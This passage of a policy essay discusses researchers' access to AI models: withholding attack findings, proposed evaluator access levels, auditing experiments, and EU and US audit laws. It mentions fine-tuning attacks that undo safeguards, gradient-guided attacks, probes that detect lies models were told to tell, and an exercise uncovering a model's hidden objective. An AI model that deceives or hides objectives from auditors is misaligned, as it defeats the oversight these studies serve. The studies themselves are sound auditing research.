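Researchers could also adopt a less familiar norm of warning colleagues before publishing work that is likely to close a feature they share. Finlayson's team collected its data just before OpenAI separated logprobs from logit bias. A team that started a month later would have paid far more for the same measurement, and a warning would have let it hurry. But if hundreds of people were told to "finish anything that combines logprobs with logit bias by March", a capable reader could work out roughly where to look while developers were still working on a fix. It would be safer for the researcher to ask the developer, as part of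 the disclosure, to give its research users advance notice of any change.

### When holding back makes sense

In the earlier example of 200 researchers who share a feature, publishing a finding that has a 5% chance of getting the feature closed gives the group an expected loss of 10v, where v is the feature's value to one researcher. Withholding a finding is most reasonable when the public would gain little from it. For example, after four papers had shown that customers could undo a model's safeguards through fine-tuning, a fifth using the same method would have warned almost nobody who didn't already know of the risk.

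Withholding an attack also protects a feature only if nobody else publishes it, and two teams independently found the weakness in OpenAI's logprobs. If there is an 80% chance that someone else will soon publish the same attack, withholding it saves the group an expected 2v instead of 10v.

Of the people in the earlier cases, Ryan Morrison of Tom's Guide came closest to arguing for restraint, but his advice to early testers was about timing, not permanent silence. Carlini's team practiced restraint but did not propose it as a duty for other researchers, and the team still published the attack.

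### How restraint becomes self-censorship

The strongest objection is that researchers who fear losing access will suppress findings the public needs. Longpre and colleagues made a version of this argument when they proposed the safe harbor. The researchers they described, like METR and Redwood after the Hugging Face breach, had not agreed to any norm of restraint. Some of them still changed what they did because they worried about how companies would respond.

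A formal norm could make this worse, because developers control the risk researchers would weigh. Suppose a finding is worth 12v to the public. At a 5% chance of closure, the expected loss is 10v and the researcher should publish. At 10%, the expected loss is 20v, and under the norm she should stay silent. A developer could therefore reduce criticism by reacting badly to it a few times, and the least tolerant developers would be criticized least.

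Even people who favor wider access sometimes treat danger and embarrassment as the same kind of problem. Charnock and colleagues list reputational damage among the security risks of giving evaluators deeper access, alongside leaks that could help attackers. A method for getting past a safety filter may be worth hiding for a while, but evidence that a model behaves in a worrying way should be public, because damage to the company's reputation is one of the few things that might make it change the model. Nondisclosure agreements, which the paper suggests as one safeguard, could keep both from the public.

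Researchers would do better to decide what to withhold by considering what an attacker could do with it, regardless of how the developer will feel. They could still set disclosure deadlines and leave out details, but they wouldn't drop a finding because it might offend a company, or have to guess whether it would.

### Three levels of access

A right to access is of little use unless someone specifies what its holder can demand. The EU's Code of Practice promises outside evaluators "appropriate" access, and Charnock and colleagues tried to define that word. They reviewed published evaluations, existing standards and research on open models, talked to experts, and proposed three levels of access, each including everything in the one before.

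| | Level 1 | Level 2 adds | Level 3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Prompts and replies, raw chain of thought, versions saved during training, versions without safety training, filters switched off | Log-probabilities, fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data, control over sampling, the filters' responses | Activations, gradients, all logits, fine-tuning with a custom loss, direct access to the filters |
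| Information | Outline of the training data, hidden instructions, list of safeguards and how well they work | Tool settings and detailed methods of the company's own tests | Breakdown of the training data, full internal reports and transcripts |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Suitable for | Minor updates and low-risk models | Large jumps in ability | Models whose release depends on the results |

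Level 1 gives evaluators far more than customers get, though they can only sample the model's replies. Level 2 adds the log-probabilities and fine-tuning that OpenAI has been removing from its public API. Level 3 lets evaluators look inside the model. Gradients, for example, show how the output would change if each internal number moved slightly, so an evaluator can calculate, rather than guess, which changes would make an attack succeed. The paper's general definition puts all fine-tuning in the deepest category, but its levels reserve only custom fine-tuning for level 3.

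The 20-day figure comes from the Code. Outsiders had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which fell short of even level 1. Charnock and colleagues found no developer that had given outsiders more than 20 days. This is evidence of common practice more than of broken rules, since Sonnet 4 came out before the Code was final. Longer tests also cause delay, and their results might apply to a version the developer never releases, because it may keep changing the model during those four weeks.

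Charnock and colleagues think developers could offer level 2 now. An API can let evaluators use some of the deeper methods while the weights stay on the company's servers. When the paper appeared in January 2026, level 3 was still untested on closed models, and the evidence for its value came from open models. Goodfire's later work inside OpenAI may count as a test on a closed model, depending on what OpenAI means by "deep access".

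The levels wouldn't help most academics, because they describe what a developer should give an evaluator who is looking for dangerous capabilities. None of them includes lasting access to the same version of a model, although the authors say independent replication depends on it.

### What an auditor can trade for access

Developers resist deep access because it could expose trade secrets. Goyal and colleagues therefore tested whether auditors could make up for shallow access with more queries or more computing power.

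The researchers simulated auditors with small neural networks called probes, which learned to reach a verdict from whatever an auditor could see of a model. They ran each combination of access, queries and probe size 64 times and looked for combinations that did equally well. If many queries with shallow access work as well as a few with deep access, an auditor who can't get one can ask for the other.

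They tried this on three tasks:

- **Fairness.** The probe estimated how far apart a classifier's average predictions were for two groups, using 1,650 small classifiers. With larger probes, more queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10. Deeper access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03.
- **Manipulation.** The probe had to notice when a developer answered a query with the model's response to a different input. The score here is the chance that the probe rates a random manipulated answer as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is guessing. With only the model's yes-or-no prediction, the score stayed at about 0.5 however many queries the probe had. Full access raised it to about 0.69 on average.
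- **Lies.** The probe judged replies from four language models with public weights, the largest with 72 billion parameters. Scored in the same way, it reached 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no activations, and 0.92 with 100 transcripts and activations from one layer. With both 3,000 transcripts and that layer, it reached 0.98.

The fairness result is encouraging for researchers who study bias, because they can measure a gap between two groups' outcomes from a model's outputs alone. A developer could therefore help them a great deal with larger credit grants, without revealing anything about the model's internals. The manipulation result is more worrying. Audits for cheating are the worst kind to leave to a developer's goodwill, because they require exactly the access that a cheating developer would refuse.

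The lie detectors were much weaker than the 0.98 score suggests. On kinds of lie the probes had not trained on, their average score fell to 0.67 even with full access and the most data, and more data sometimes lowered it. The researchers behind the data set had also told the models to lie, and such lies may be easier to detect than those a model tells for its own reasons. The paper's charts of equal performance also use the best of the 64 runs, so they show what an auditor could achieve with some luck.

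Other evidence favors deep access more strongly. Goyal and colleagues cite an exercise in which a team with a model's weights and training data uncovered the model's hidden objective, but a team with only API access did not.

### What the law requires

The European Union has the broadest rules in force. Its AI Act places duties on companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models. Companies can meet these duties by signing and following the Code or by other means, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* explains. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter expected the duties to apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, according to the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

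Companies that sign the code of practice must have independent outsiders evaluate their models. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a company is exempt if it shows that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or that it couldn't find a qualified evaluator. Charnock and colleagues read the code as also requiring signatories to give outside evaluators access after release to the chain of thought and to the model versions with the fewest safeguards. This access comes closest to what independent researchers want, but it is only for evaluators of severe risks.

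The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on these models since August 2, 2026, and it can demand access to a model itself. It needs skilled staff to use that power, and the Code's lead drafters think it has far too few. They urged it to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people and cited Britain's AISI as an example of how to hire experts, though AISI has no legal right to test models.

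In the United States, California and New York require developers to publish safety plans but have no clear way to check that companies follow them, according to the law firm Akerman. Illinois went further on July 6, 2026, when its governor signed SB 315. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state law to require large AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The audits begin on January 1, 2028, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

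The Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315* entitles a developer's auditor to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. The developer can't make payment depend on the result, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. But the developer chooses the auditor, can require the auditor to read documents on site, and can forbid notes and copies. It then publishes the report with redactions for trade secrets, security and public safety. The auditor checks whether the developer follows its safety plan and the law's other requirements, and might do so without testing a model.

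The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would give auditors more access. Large developers would have to hire an annual auditor with access to staff and systems as well as documents. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to hire a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department. Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the bill on July 23, 2026 (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026), and it was still listed in committee in September (LegiScan, *US HB9925*).

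The verifier would judge both whether the developer follows its safety measures and whether those measures are good enough. It would report at least every six months, to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't edit the findings before officials saw them. It would also have to describe any important limits on its access. These terms are stronger than those of any embedded evaluator at OpenAI or Anthropic, because a developer that refused access could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day.

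| Rule | Status | Who has a right to access | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code | Enforceable since August 2026 | The Commission, and evaluators chosen under the Code | Assessing severe risks |
| Illinois SB 315 | Audits start in 2028 | One auditor hired by the developer | Checking compliance |
| FRONTIER Act | In committee in September 2026 | A hired auditor and, at the largest companies, a licensed verifier | Checking compliance and judging safety |

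None of these rules gives a university researcher access to log-probabilities, fine-tuning or old models. Under the Illinois law and the federal bill, a member of the public can report a serious safety incident to officials. Officials must review reports from developers but can choose whether to review those from the public. The Illinois law also bars private lawsuits under it, so a researcher who loses access can't use it to sue.

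The federal bill could make developers slower to open features to the public. It lists a new fine-tuning service and the release of weights as examples of changes that may require a new risk assessment and a public report. This is a reasonable precaution, but closing a service would not require a report. The bill doesn't count sharing a model mainly for evaluation as deployment, so a developer could give testers early access without first publishing a report. An earlier version of SB 315 from the Illinois General Assembly has a similar exception that also mentions research.

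The bill would also limit shutdowns like Fable's. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Commerce secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, but a provisional order would expire after 45 days. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first. Federal officials could not restrict a frontier model because of such a risk in any other way. They might still use export controls, as they did in June, by giving a different reason. The bill would also block state rules on audits and incident reports, so it could stop the Illinois audits before they begin.

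Lawmakers who want to include academics have a precedent in the EU's Digital Services Act, which Goyal and colleagues cite as a law that already requires audits. Under Article 40, a national regulator can approve researchers who study certain risks to society, and the largest online platforms must then give them data. A platform can ask the regulator to change a request, for example to protect security or trade secrets, but it can't choose the researchers. A similar rule for AI could let a regulator approve a study that needs log-probabilities. It would still favor researchers affiliated with universities, as registration under the safe harbor would.

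### Open-weight models as a substitute

Researchers who download a model's weights no longer need its developer's cooperation. They can read every logit and activation, train the model on any data with any loss function, and rerun an experiment years later on the same version. This amounts to level 3 access to the model itself, with no time limit. Much of what the field knows about these deeper methods comes from downloadable models, including Goyal and colleagues' results on lies and the later work on emergent misalignment.

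Researchers who run published models themselves need hardware rather than a developer's permission. At two bytes per weight, a model with 72 billion parameters takes up 144 gigabytes, too much for a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. A group that can't afford the machines depends on whoever provides its computing power instead of on a developer. Access to new models still depends on goodwill, since a developer can decline to publish the next model's weights.

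Open models are a good substitute for closed ones when a question concerns language models in general, such as whether narrow training can change a model's wider behavior, but a poor one when it concerns a particular product. An experiment on Llama can't show whether OpenAI's filters stop a given attack, how often Claude misses a bug, whether Google's summaries leave out something important, or whether a company monitors the agents it uses internally. And if only the strongest closed models have a dangerous ability, researchers won't find it in weaker open ones.

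Even results about models in general may not carry over from open models to closed ones. In Goyal and colleagues' lie-detection test, a probe given only the text of a reply scored 0.78 on Mistral's model and 0.91 on Google's Gemma. Full access added 0.21 for Mistral but only 0.08 for Gemma. If two open models of similar size differ this much, an auditor can't assume that a closed model will resemble either. A lie detector that works on Llama must be retested on GPT-6 Astra before anyone relies on it there, and if it uses activations, only someone with access to Astra's internals can run that test.
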